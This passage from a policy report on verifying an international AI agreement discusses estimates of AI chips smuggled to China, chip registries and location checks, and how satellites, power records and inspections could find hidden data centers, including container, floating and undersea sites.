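The enforcement body can estimate how many chips have left legal channels directly, rather than by subtraction. The best-studied case is smuggling to China in breach of American export controls. Epoch estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents there by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimates the number of diverted chips in two ways and blends the results. The first method counts chips as they leave legal channels. Epoch adds up the diversions alleged in indictments and by journalists, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then discounts for false or exaggerated allegations and scales up for undiscovered cases. This gives a median of 530,000. The second method estimates sales on the black market inside China by multiplying the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, which gives 700,000.

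Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's median guess is 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, with a range from 10% to 80% (a note to the same report gives 10% to 60%). If investigators had confirmed 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the true total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at 10%.

The documented total also depends heavily on two cases, which make up almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 and neither of which has been proven in court. In the first, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of hardware through a front company. Epoch counts this as about 141,000 H100-equivalents, although the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China. The second involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore.

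The Megaspeed case is a chip balance for a single company. According to press reports quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, or about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The gap does not show where the chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, reports that Megaspeed's owners are hard to identify and may have ties to China.

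Two other estimates are available for comparison. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a publication on Chinese technology and policy, extended that estimate to 2025. The table uses the figures in Epoch's comparison.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range (H100-equivalents) |
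|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 466,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

The estimates agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS number, and Epoch modeled its black-market calculation on the CNAS method. Epoch's two calculations share some cases, and Epoch acknowledges that averaging them narrows the range. The wider span of the two separate results, from 180,000 to 2.3 million, would be safer for planning.

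Following individual shipments finds far less. C4ADS identified 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total, which would buy only a few hundred H100s.

The Chinese government could probably find many of the buyers of smuggled chips if it wanted to. Selling such chips is legal inside China, and one order in Epoch's list, for 2,400 chips, was for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. An American agency working alone would have to treat the 660,000 chips as missing, but under a joint regime companies might declare many of them in the first round, provided that China ordered them to and did not withhold some of the chips.

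### Could governments find 98.5%?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has the most optimistic published estimate. In July 2026 the group published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to control AI development together. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor, says the group thinks the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips.

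Most chips sit in giant data centers that are hard to hide. Governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. They would then move the chips they find to licensed data centers where each side can send auditors. Other auditors at the factories would make sure that new chips also go to those data centers.

In its supplement on covert projects, the group assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does so competently, while the United States carries out its own part of the plan well. The group's 80% range for the share of the world's AI computing power that China could then obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation is 0.1% to 1.4%. The essay's 1.5% is therefore near the pessimistic end. But "without unambiguous evidence" is a narrower test than "not located", since the United States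 might suspect a diversion without knowing where the chips are. Members of the group had different intuitions about covert projects and say they remain very uncertain.

A 1.5% share of a stock of 20.2 million is about 300,000, or thirty sites of 10,000. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029, and 1.5% of that is 3 million. The same small percentage could therefore mean ten times as many sites by then.

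The governments would find it hard to tell whether they had succeeded. Suppose they find 98.5% of the chips they believe exist, and their estimate of production could be off by 2% either way. Anything from none to about 3.4% of the chips could still be missing. To confirm the 98.5%, they would need a much more accurate estimate of total production, which probably means getting serial numbers from every manufacturer. For chips made in China before the agreement, the United States would have to rely on records from China, the country it is trying to check.

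The 15% that Epoch placed in facilities is less of an objection to Plan A's 98.5%, because the governments in the scenario have company records and inspectors. Most of the gap is due to the paperwork problem described above, which a determined government could probably solve. The last few percent are much harder, and smuggling gives some reason to doubt that they could be located. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips already make up about 3% of the world's stock, twice the share that Plan A would leave unlocated, and they accumulated while the United States was trying to prevent it. Locating 98.5% looks achievable if China declares its smuggled chips, but optimistic otherwise.

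### Registries and location checks

A chip registry would keep the balance up to date, so the enforcement body would not have to start again every year. The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number when it left the factory. The old and new holders would both report every sale or move, and inspectors would visit a sample of sites to compare the entries with the chips. If a chip dropped out of the record, the registry would still show its last known holder and the date of its last entry.

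American policy groups have proposed steps in this direction. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes a notification requirement for AI chips in the export rules. The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security track where American chips are sold, and that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation.

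A registry's reliability depends on the checks behind it. The order for the appliance maker was large enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled. One visit around the time of delivery would in any case be weak evidence of where chips are a year later.

Location verification could be used to check where chips are between visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version based on signal delay. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip sends back a reply signed with a key that only it holds, and the server measures the round-trip time. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip with a round-trip time of 10 milliseconds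 can be at most 1,000 kilometers away. Network congestion or detours can make a chip look farther away than it is, but not closer. Using several servers in different places narrows down the chip's location.

This would show that a chip sold to Malaysia is not in northern China, but not which building it is in, so it couldn't distinguish a declared data center from an undeclared one in the same city. It therefore suits export controls better than a search within one country. Scher and Thiergart, who work at MIRI, count the imprecision as an advantage, since governments may accept a system that reveals only a chip's general location. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that honest owners could also use it to prove that their chips have not gone to a restricted buyer, which would make compliance less of a burden.

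The main technical weakness is the secret key. If someone extracted it, the chip's reported location could not be trusted, so Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering first. A chip that stops responding may be broken, switched off or stolen, so the enforcement body would still need to send someone to look.

There are fewer options for chips already sold. Scher and Thiergart suggest adding a second processor beside an existing chip to report its location, but an engineer needs access to the chip to install it. Inspectors could also count existing chips and put up cameras to check that they aren't moved, which needs no new technology. Both approaches work only where the owner is known and cooperates. They can't find undeclared chips, but they help the search indirectly by making the count of located chips more reliable and leaving fewer chips unaccounted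 for.

No American law yet requires a registry or location checks. The Chip Security Act would be a first step, and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has urged Congress to pass it, but Congress had not done so by early December 2026. The Act concerns exports, so it would not add chips inside the United States to the record.

### Tracking chips instead of looking for buildings

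Scher and Thiergart conclude that an enforcement body should mainly track chips and the supply chain that makes them, "rather than hoping to detect secret data centers". They give four reasons, some stronger than others.

They argue first that advances in distributed training will let many data centers work as one, so a search for large buildings could miss a large training run. They give the example of sites with about 5,000 chips, and the argument is convincing at that size. It is weaker for networks of very small nodes, which waste most of their computing power in Rahman's simulation.

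They also say that covert data centers may be hard to detect, and Koopmanschap and Barten later found this to be true of smaller sites. This is a good reason not to rely on searching for buildings, but it doesn't by itself show that tracking chips works any better.

Tracking chips should also produce fewer false alarms than looking for large power supplies, because chips are closer to what the rules are meant to control. A building with a large power supply may be smelting aluminum, while an AI chip has few uses besides AI. But a chip's location doesn't reveal what it is computing, so tracking has to be combined with monitoring at the site.

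The most important reason is that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten agree, and think covert factories for frontier AI chips are infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years. Even if simpler chips become good enough for a violation, a secret factory would be larger and easier to find than the secret data centers it supplied.

These reasons make a strong case for tracking every new chip. But Scher and Thiergart's method can only start once the enforcement body knows where each chip is. Tracking can start at the factory for a chip made next year, but for one sold in 2024 it has to start with the owner's declaration, checked by inspectors. If the owner never declares the chip, it never enters the system. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data centers as well as chips.

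This gap should shrink as a share of the total. If computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip went into the registry, the chips that existed at the start would make up about 15% of the world's capacity after two years and 6% after three, even if none of them broke down. But a violator would still have the same number of old chips, and better algorithms would let those chips do more. At that growth rate, starting the registry a year later would also leave an enforcement body with 2.6 times as much untracked computing power to look for.

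## What satellites and power records can find

Unregistered chips still use electricity and give off heat. An enforcement body can look for their power and cooling equipment in satellite images, or for their electricity use in utility records. Both methods work fairly well for large sites, but searches for smaller ones mostly turn up hospitals, hotels and cold stores.

### What gives a building away

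Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of large data centers describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory. Modern AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment extends outdoors, usually as rectangular units with fans on top. Backup generators stand in rows along the building. A substation connects the site to the grid, though in China and some other countries it is often in its own building.

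Most of these features are visible in images with pixels of 50 centimeters or smaller, but the small fans on some chillers are visible only with pixels under 30 centimeters, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Analysts can also use a building's surroundings to identify it. A large flat-roofed hall with only trucks and loading bays around it, for example, is probably a warehouse.

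A site is easiest to spot during construction. FAS puts the usual time from concept to commissioning at 18 to 30 months, so even occasional images should catch some of the work. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with 10-meter pixels, which are too coarse to show a fan but can show cleared land and new buildings. Until the roof covers the foundations, an analyst may also be able to use images of them to estimate how many rows of racks the hall will hold.

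Heat is another clue. Scher and Thiergart suggest using infrared satellites to look for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because the chips run constantly. The signal depends heavily on how much power the site uses. Spread over a square 100 meters on a side, 10 MW of heat comes to 1,000 watts per square meter, about as much as midday sunshine delivers. Over the same area, 100 H100-equivalents would give off 10 watts per square meter. Much of the heat leaves as warm air or water vapor, so a thermal camera would pick up less than these figures suggest. Epoch uses thermal images from drones, but mainly to check whether known sites are running.

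### How the traces shrink

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents usually removes its 10 MW of heat with cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, though the building may cover only 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look unusual.

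A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents is too small for cooling towers to make economic sense. It usually has air-cooled chillers instead, which are long boxes on the roof or on a pad next to the building. Many hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and offices have the same ones. The outdoor units of a 12-meter container with 100 H100-equivalents look like ordinary commercial air conditioning, which 43% of American commercial buildings have.

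The contrast between the two larger sizes looks weaker in the paper's percentages than in its text. Central chillers appear on 3% of American commercial buildings, and cooling towers appear on 3% of the smaller buildings. Either feature would pick out roughly 30,000 in every million buildings. The better clue at 10 MW is the amount of cooling relative to the size of the building, which an analyst has to measure and can't get just by spotting a tower.

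Newer chips also do more computing for the same amount of electricity and heat. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents running on 237 MW. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, which is about 2.7 times as much compute per megawatt. If hidden sites improved at the same pace, one that gave off 10 MW of heat would hold over 20,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. Violators who could still obtain new chips would become harder to find without reducing their compute, though those with only old chips would not benefit.

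### Clymer's classifier

The claim that satellites reliably find sites above 10 MW comes from a 2025 test by Joshua Clymer. He built a classifier, a program that labels each image as showing a data center or not. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognized every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). One of the smallest was a university cluster.

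Koopmanschap and Barten don't report the number of large sites in the sample or the false-alarm rate, and the result is hard to interpret without them. If the classifier recognized ten large sites out of ten, the test could not rule out a miss rate of 25% with much confidence, because a classifier with that miss rate would still get a perfect score about one time in eighteen. With thirty out of thirty, the highest plausible miss rate would fall to about 10%. A high detection rate also means little without the false-alarm rate, because a classifier can find more data centers by flagging more buildings of every kind.

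The four misses are equally weak evidence. A program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier may start to fail anywhere in that range. And it included only sites that were already known.

A better-documented project shows how much a small test can overstate a program's accuracy. For *OGNet*, Sheng, Irvin and colleagues (2020) trained a program to recognize oil refineries in aerial photographs. In a test on 706 images, it found all nine refineries. Across the continental United States, it found 108 of the 147 refineries in public databases, or 73.5%. Close to half of the misses came from wrong coordinates in the databases, but the detection rate would still have been only about 85% without those errors. Refineries are also larger than most data centers, and these were not hidden.

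### What analysts have found with images and permits

Recognizing a data center in an image is easier than knowing where to look. Epoch AI usually starts its searches from company announcements, news stories, commercial databases or social media posts. The New York Times reported that Amazon was building data centers in Mississippi, and Epoch's analysts knew only that some were in Madison County. They searched images of the county, found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings because they looked like a known Amazon site in Indiana. While looking for a Meta data center in Ohio, the analysts also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by chance in the same business park.

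This approach has improved quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten quote Epoch's estimate of 15% coverage for November 2025, when 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* described the project. By December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that its catalogue covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Since the world total has been growing 2.6-fold a year, the catalogued capacity must have grown about eightfold. Some of that growth probably comes from very large new sites that were never hard to find. Epoch still warns that it may be missing many sites under 100 MW, which together could hold a lot of compute.

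Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its size quite well. In 2024, Heim and Pilz argued that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. Epoch gets around part of this problem by measuring the cooling equipment:

chips and other computing equipment (MW) = cooling per unit × number of units ÷ overhead

The overhead covers heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. One building at the Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model put their total capacity at 210.5 MW, and the water flow stated in a permit implies about 212 MW. Epoch expects its estimates of the power a site's computing equipment draws to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. It has also made large errors. For a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling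 towers, and the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Permits show some details that satellite images don't. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute the air, and the application may list the number of generators, the planned buildings and the owner. But how much local governments publish varies within the United States and even more around the world.

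Even if its owner isn't trying to hide it, a site far larger than 10,000 H100-equivalents can lack the most useful clue, which is visible cooling fans. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet one building can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

FAS used images to check what companies said about their sites. Khazna, a data center builder in the United Arab Emirates, announced on April 21, 2025, that the steel structures of its planned 100 MW site in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 shows that workers hadn't finished the foundations, and what looks like the steel was only nearing completion in August. Photographs taken from an airplane in spring 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, although the company had permission for only 15.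 It began removing the extra turbines after public complaints.

In both cases, people already knew where to look. An image of the Ajman site from May 2024, five months before the project was announced, shows two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which could have been the start of many kinds of project. FAS concludes that satellite images are good for following construction but not well suited to finding data centers from scratch, partly because recent images are harder to obtain and finished sites change little. Detailed images are also expensive, with FAS giving prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. The continental United States covers about 8 million square kilometers, so a single set of images would cost at least $120 million, or $2.4 billion at $300 per square kilometer. An enforcement body would do better to look for new construction in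 the free images first and buy detailed ones only for the places that need a closer look.

### Power records

A data center uses a large amount of electricity at a nearly constant rate, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Utilities can look for this pattern in their records, as some do to find illegal cryptocurrency mines. The records also list an address and customer name for each match, so nobody has to search satellite images to find the site.

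The search is again difficult because many ordinary sites look the same. The table uses estimates that Koopmanschap and Barten take from Pilz and Heim's 2023 figures. These don't include a count of sites above 1 MW, so that row gives only the range between the other two figures.

| H100-equivalents | Steady load | Data centers worldwide with at least that load | Other customers with similar loads |
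|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 335 to 1,325 | Crypto mines, smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, large campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1,325 to 30,000 | Large hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, telephone exchanges |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10,000 to 30,000 | Mid-size businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations |

The count for 10 MW is probably too low, because it leaves out Chinese facilities and data centers that companies run for themselves. The US government has separately identified 137 American crypto mines with a total capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Even so, a national agency could probably check every customer with a steady load of 10 MW or more. It could compare them with the list of known data centers, rule out the smelters and paper mills, and send inspectors to the rest.

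At 1 MW the list would be much longer, and at 100 kW checking every customer would be impractical, because the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers. A utility could narrow them down to those with steady loads, but that would still include supermarkets and cold stores, which run refrigeration all night.

### Cooperation and concealment

Only satellites work without anyone's permission. Drones and airplanes can take much sharper pictures, including from the side, but a government can close its airspace. Power records require the utilities to cooperate. A national agency searching its own territory could use all three, while a rival state's intelligence service may have to rely on satellites, spies and intercepted communications. The countries an outsider would most want to search are also likely to publish the fewest permits.

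Sensors on the ground can pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions from a site. Koopmanschap and Barten regard them as a way to confirm a suspicion, because someone must first place them near the suspected building. They may be most useful for underground sites, which are hidden from cameras. Intercepting network traffic probably helps less, since a training cluster's distinctive traffic stays inside the building.

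All the results so far come from sites whose owners weren't hiding them. Deliberate concealment would lower every detection rate in this section, and no one has published a test of how much. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cautions that well-hidden sites with strong security, including any under water, would be hard to find using satellite images, company records and similar sources. It suggests that images help most when inspectors can also visit suspected sites.

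However, a site that stays out of utility records by generating its own electricity may have generators that are visible from above, as the turbines in Memphis were. An enforcement body can also compare overhead images with utility records. A lot of cooling equipment next to a building with a small electricity bill should interest inspectors more than either fact would alone.

### Why most alarms would be false

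A search method that looks accurate can still produce almost nothing but false alarms if its targets are rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country has 5 million candidate buildings, 100 of them hidden sites. A satellite search flags 90% of the hidden sites and 1% of the other buildings. The enforcement body then gets 90 real hits and about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one flagged building in 556 is a hidden site, and each false alarm costs money to check.

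Before the search, there is one hidden site for every 50,000 innocent buildings. The method flags 90% of hidden sites and 1% of innocent buildings, which improves the odds by a factor of 90. Among flagged buildings, there is therefore about one hidden site for every 556 innocent ones. Hidden sites would have to be much more common for the same method to give good odds.

The same thing happened to Sheng and colleagues. In their test, three-quarters of the images that the program flagged showed refineries. They then used it to search about 5.1 million image tiles across the continental United States. After they removed two regions with many false alarms, 1,902 flagged places remained, of which 114, or 6%, were refineries. Another 336 were petroleum terminals, which they were also glad to find, but the other 1,452 were false alarms, typically grain elevators, water treatment works and chemical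 plants. The share of correct flags fell because refineries were much rarer in the national search (about one tile in 35,000, compared with one image in 78 in the test), not because the program had become worse at telling refineries from other buildings.

Adding a second method can eliminate most false alarms. Suppose power records are as accurate as satellite images and their errors are independent, meaning a mistake by one method doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If the enforcement body follows up only buildings that both methods flag, it keeps 81 of the 90 real hits but only about 500 of the 50,000 false alarms. One in seven of the buildings flagged by both is a hidden site, and inspectors could realistically visit all 581.

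But the two methods' errors are unlikely to be independent. Koopmanschap and Barten call the methods independent because a building that looks normal may still have an unusual power draw, and vice versa. That is true of some buildings, but the innocent ones that satellites flag would mostly have heavy cooling, which usually goes with heavy electricity use. Both methods would flag a cold store for the same reason. If power records wrongly flagged 30% of the buildings that satellites had already wrongly flagged, instead of 1%, 15,000 false alarms would remain, and only about one flagged building in 186 would be a hidden site.

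The methods also tend to miss the same targets. A container with 100 H100-equivalents has ordinary cooling and an ordinary electricity bill, so neither method is likely to flag it, and using both adds little. To catch more sites, the enforcement body could follow up every building that either method flags. If the methods' errors were independent, this would find 99 of the 100 hidden sites but also produce nearly 100,000 false alarms. It would find only 90 sites if both methods missed the same ten.

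The enforcement body can improve its odds more reliably by searching fewer buildings. Suppose a tip places a hidden site in a county with 5,000 candidate buildings. The same satellite method would wrongly flag about 50 of them and have a 90% chance of flagging the right one. A small team could visit every flagged building. Epoch found the Amazon site in Madison County in a similar way.

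## Compute in containers, on ships and under the sea

The searches described so far are for fixed buildings. Several companies now sell AI data centers that arrive by truck, and others are designing ones that float or sit on the seabed. Nearly all of these are ordinary commercial projects, but an enforcement body still has to know how much compute each platform can carry and when it is easiest to find.

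### Containers and trucks

In *AI workloads accelerate adoption of modular data centers*, Jaggers, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, traces the shipping-container data center to Sun's Project Blackbox of 2006. Jaggers says interest is growing because AI chips need more power and cooling than most companies' server rooms can supply. Most prefabricated data centers can be running within six months, compared with 12 to 24 months for conventional ones.

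One container can now hold far more compute than in 2018. Koopmanschap and Barten based their 12-meter container, with its 100 kW load, on a product from that year. Computer Weekly's *First HPE datacentre modules set to land at Derbyshire AI site* reports that an HPE container of the same length now supports up to 1.5 MW. That is enough to power about 1,500 H100s, or more compute with newer chips.

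A site like that is also easier to find. HPE sells the cooling and power equipment as separate modules, so the container is only one part of a small industrial plant. Assembling and connecting everything takes seven to eight months. Carbon3.ai, which plans AI data centers at around 40 sites in the UK, is starting with five of the containers on a former landfill in Derbyshire, where gas from the waste will power them. Techzine's *Containerized data centers help avoid many pitfalls in AI deployments* says HPE's units would fit on a truck or a train car, but they are hard to move once connected.

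Smaller units can move faster. Armada and Carahsoft (2026) describe units ranging from suitcase-sized kits to a 20-foot container to megawatt-scale systems, and say that the US Navy used the 20-foot version aboard the USS Cooperstown during an exercise in 2025. In May, Armada (2026) said that an allied country's defense organization had fielded one of its units in six days. Udinmwen (2026) reports that Palantir, a software company with many military customers, has its own version with Nvidia's B300 chips. An enforcement body is unlikely to get permission to inspect equipment on a warship or at a front line, so it would need another way to account for these chips.

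Setup time limits how often a container can usefully move. If each move took six days and the owner moved the container once a month, the chips would be idle a fifth of the time. A container that needs seven months of assembly would hardly ever run if it moved often. The mobile missile launchers that aircraft hunted in Iraq in 1991 could drive off within minutes, but neither of these containers could.

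Because there are so few manufacturers, a government could also require them to report every buyer and delivery address. HPE told Computer Weekly that it had delivered its containers to around ten projects, with one to six containers at each. Armada plans to build its megawatt-scale units at a dedicated factory in Arizona, and EconoTimes' *Armada and Johnson Controls Start Continuous Data Center Production in Dublin* (2026) reports that a second production site opened in Dublin on November 11, with its first unit bound for Norway. A reporting requirement would not cover containers that someone had fitted out privately.

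### Fuel and repairs

A container with 100 H100-equivalents draws 100 kW day and night, or 2,400 kWh a day. A diesel generator produces roughly 3.7 kWh per liter, so powering the container without a grid connection would take about 650 liters of diesel a day. The table repeats this calculation for larger sites, assuming that a road tanker delivers 20,000 liters.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Diesel per day | One tanker lasts |
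|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 650 liters | 31 days |
| 1,500 | 1.5 MW | 9,700 liters | 2 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 65,000 liters | 7 hours |

The price of fuel wouldn't deter anyone. At an assumed $1 a liter, the smallest site would burn less than $250,000 of fuel a year, while its chips would cost about $3 million. The deliveries are a bigger problem for the owner, because each one involves a supplier, a driver and an invoice. A 10 MW site would need three or more tankers a day, which neighbors would notice. The smallest site would need only one a month, which would look much like a delivery to a farm or a quarry, so fuel records have the same weakness as electricity records for sites that small. They are still useful when investigators already suspect a particular company or area.

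A grid connection makes the fuel deliveries unnecessary, but it gives the container an address and an entry in the utility's records.

The chips also need repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s, which Rahman converts to one for every 50,000 hours of a chip's running time. At that rate, a container with 100 chips would have an interruption about every three weeks. Restarting the software fixes some interruptions, and an owner may leave a few dead chips in place. Over a year or two, though, somebody with the right skills and spare parts probably has to visit several times.

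### Why movement hurts training more than running

A moving container has to communicate by satellite or mobile network, and the speed of that link matters a great deal for training. The table lists the cheapest networks in Rahman's simulation that match a 10^25 FLOP training run on a single cluster. As before, no node exceeds 16 H100-equivalents and the run lasts about two years.

| Bandwidth | Nodes | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute (FLOP) |
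|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbps | 3,082 | $2.8 billion | 9.5×10^24 |
| 30 Mbps | 168 | $119 million | 6.2×10^24 |
| Chinese average (47 Mbps upload) | 38 | $34 million | 6.0×10^24 |
| US average (57 Mbps upload) | 34 | $31 million | 6.3×10^24 |
| 100 Mbps | 34 | $31 million | 6.4×10^24 |
| 1,000 Mbps | 16 | $13 million | 5.7×10^24 |

A rough calculation shows why slow connections make training less efficient. If each parameter of a 160-billion-parameter model takes two bytes and the nodes compress their updates 150-fold, each update is about 2.1 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 3 minutes at 100 Mbps, 9 or 10 minutes at 30 Mbps, and 28 minutes at 10 Mbps. The nodes must either wait for that time or train alone for longer between exchanges, which lets their copies of the model drift apart. In Rahman's 30 Mbps network, the nodes take 61 steps between exchanges instead of 19, and the run needs five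 times as many nodes.

The $2.8 billion figure should be read with care because the two prices are for different models. The 10 Mbps network splits the model between pairs of nodes and ends up with about 50% more quality-adjusted compute than the 100 Mbps network. Rahman also says heavier compression would keep training workable on slow links, which suggests the cost at 10 Mbps could fall as compression improves.

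Consumer satellite and mobile services have typically offered upload speeds of about 10 to 20 Mbps, although speeds vary widely by place, equipment and time of day. That range falls between the table's two most expensive rows, where hardware costs roughly 4 to 90 times as much as at 100 Mbps. Satellite delay makes almost no difference, because sending an update takes thousands of times longer than the signal's round trip.

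Rahman points out that a faster connection costs little compared with the chips in a node. But the fastest connections usually come through a cable, and an owner who parks beside a fiber line to get one gives up most of the benefit of being mobile.

Running a finished model needs far less communication than training one. At about four bytes per token, 10 Mbps carries roughly 300,000 tokens a second, probably more than 100 H100s would produce with a large model. A container running a model can also shut down, move and start again without delaying copies of the model elsewhere. A node that leaves a training network for a week has to download the current version of the model when it returns. An enforcement body that finds AI chips on a truck or a small vessel should therefore suspect that someone is running a model there before it suspects that the chips are part of a large training run.

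### Barges and ships

Floating data centers can be much larger than containers, but most of the planned ones would stay in port. The Maritime Executive's *MOL and Hitachi to Study Converting Old Ships to Floating Data Centers* (2026) describes a feasibility study by the shipping company MOL and the technology group Hitachi. MOL says that it could convert an old ship in a year and that a car carrier's 54,000 square meters of floor space would rival one of Japan's largest data centers. The first converted ship would open in 2027 at the earliest. Maruccia writes in *Hitachi and MOL plan to turn retired ships into floating data centers* that the ships would remain moored and depend on connections to land.

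A consortium led by MOL's competitor NYK announced a similar concept in October. The consortium chose ports because access, telecommunications and independent power are still difficult farther offshore, according to MarineLink's *NYK-Led Consortium Develops Floating Data Center Concept for Ports* (2026). *Floating Data Centers Move Toward Infrastructure Scale* (Chernicoff, 2026) reports that other companies are working on designs ranging from 30 MW barges to 200 MW concepts.

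None of these would be hard to find. A 30 MW barge could power about 30,000 H100-equivalents. It would spend months in a shipyard and then sit at a berth that the port authority assigns. If it sailed, it would have to disconnect from its power and data cables.

Vessels designed for the open ocean so far have little computing capacity. The American startup Panthalassa is building steel vessels that turn wave motion into electricity for chips on board and send the results to land by satellite. Hindustan Times' *A Wave-Powered Data Center Will Soon Be Bobbing Around in the Pacific* reports that the first of its Ocean 3 series has reached Everett, Washington, for final checks. The vessel is 170 feet (52 meters) long and generates about 30 kW, enough for around 30 H100s. Its successor, planned for 2027, should generate about 200 kW. Powering 10,000 H100-equivalents would take 50 of those, and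 each would exceed the 16 H100-equivalents at which the MIRI draft requires registration.

Panthalassa intends its vessels for running models, according to ITPro's *‘Panthalassa has opened the ocean frontier’*. The likely reason is that training large models requires moving huge amounts of data, as Fox News' *AI data centers may soon ride ocean waves* explains. ITPro also describes a plan by the company Aikido to combine a data center with a floating wind turbine. Aikido would start with a 100 kW unit off Norway by the end of 2026, followed in 2028 by a 15 to 18 MW unit off the British coast. The second unit would be large enough to concern even an enforcement body with a high threshold.

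At sea, Panthalassa's vessels have no anchor or cable and steer themselves. On the high seas, inspectors would normally need consent from the state where a vessel is registered. But workers first have to assemble each vessel in a coastal factory and tow it out on its side, according to Jacobs in *This startup just raised $140 million to build wave-powered AI data centers*. Fifty steel hulls of that size would be easy to spot at the factory, but finding them again in the northern Pacific could take a long time.

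### The seabed

An underwater data center is normally a sealed capsule with a cable to shore for power and data. Seawater cools it and hides it from cameras. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examine whether a state could train a frontier model on 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea, and whether others would detect it.

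Existing projects are far smaller. Microsoft ran a capsule with 864 servers off Orkney in Scotland from 2018 to 2020 and formally ended the project in 2024. The capsule drew 240 kW and contained no AI chips of the kind discussed here. The Chinese company Highlander, the only commercial operator, has placed two commercial modules off Hainan. Its newer site near Shanghai began operating in May 2026 at 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned, but it isn't completely submerged. Teague and colleagues found no independent confirmation that another company, Subsea Cloud, is operating any capsules.

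The hypothetical cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW, more than 600 times as much as Microsoft's capsule. Maintenance is a much bigger obstacle than power or cooling, because submarine cables already carry gigawatts and the sea can absorb the heat. At the failure rate Meta reported, a cluster of 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the fault by reseating or cleaning a connection, but a fault in a sealed capsule remains until a crew lifts the whole capsule out of the water.

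Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's undersea capsule failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The dry nitrogen inside probably helped by preventing corrosion, but Teague and colleagues point out that it would not prevent failures in the optical links that connect a training cluster. They think a rich state could compensate with spare equipment and extra connections, though this would take a lot of money and time.

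#### Heat and sound

Heat would seldom reveal such a cluster. Teague and colleagues estimate how much it would warm the water as follows:

temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth over which the water mixes)

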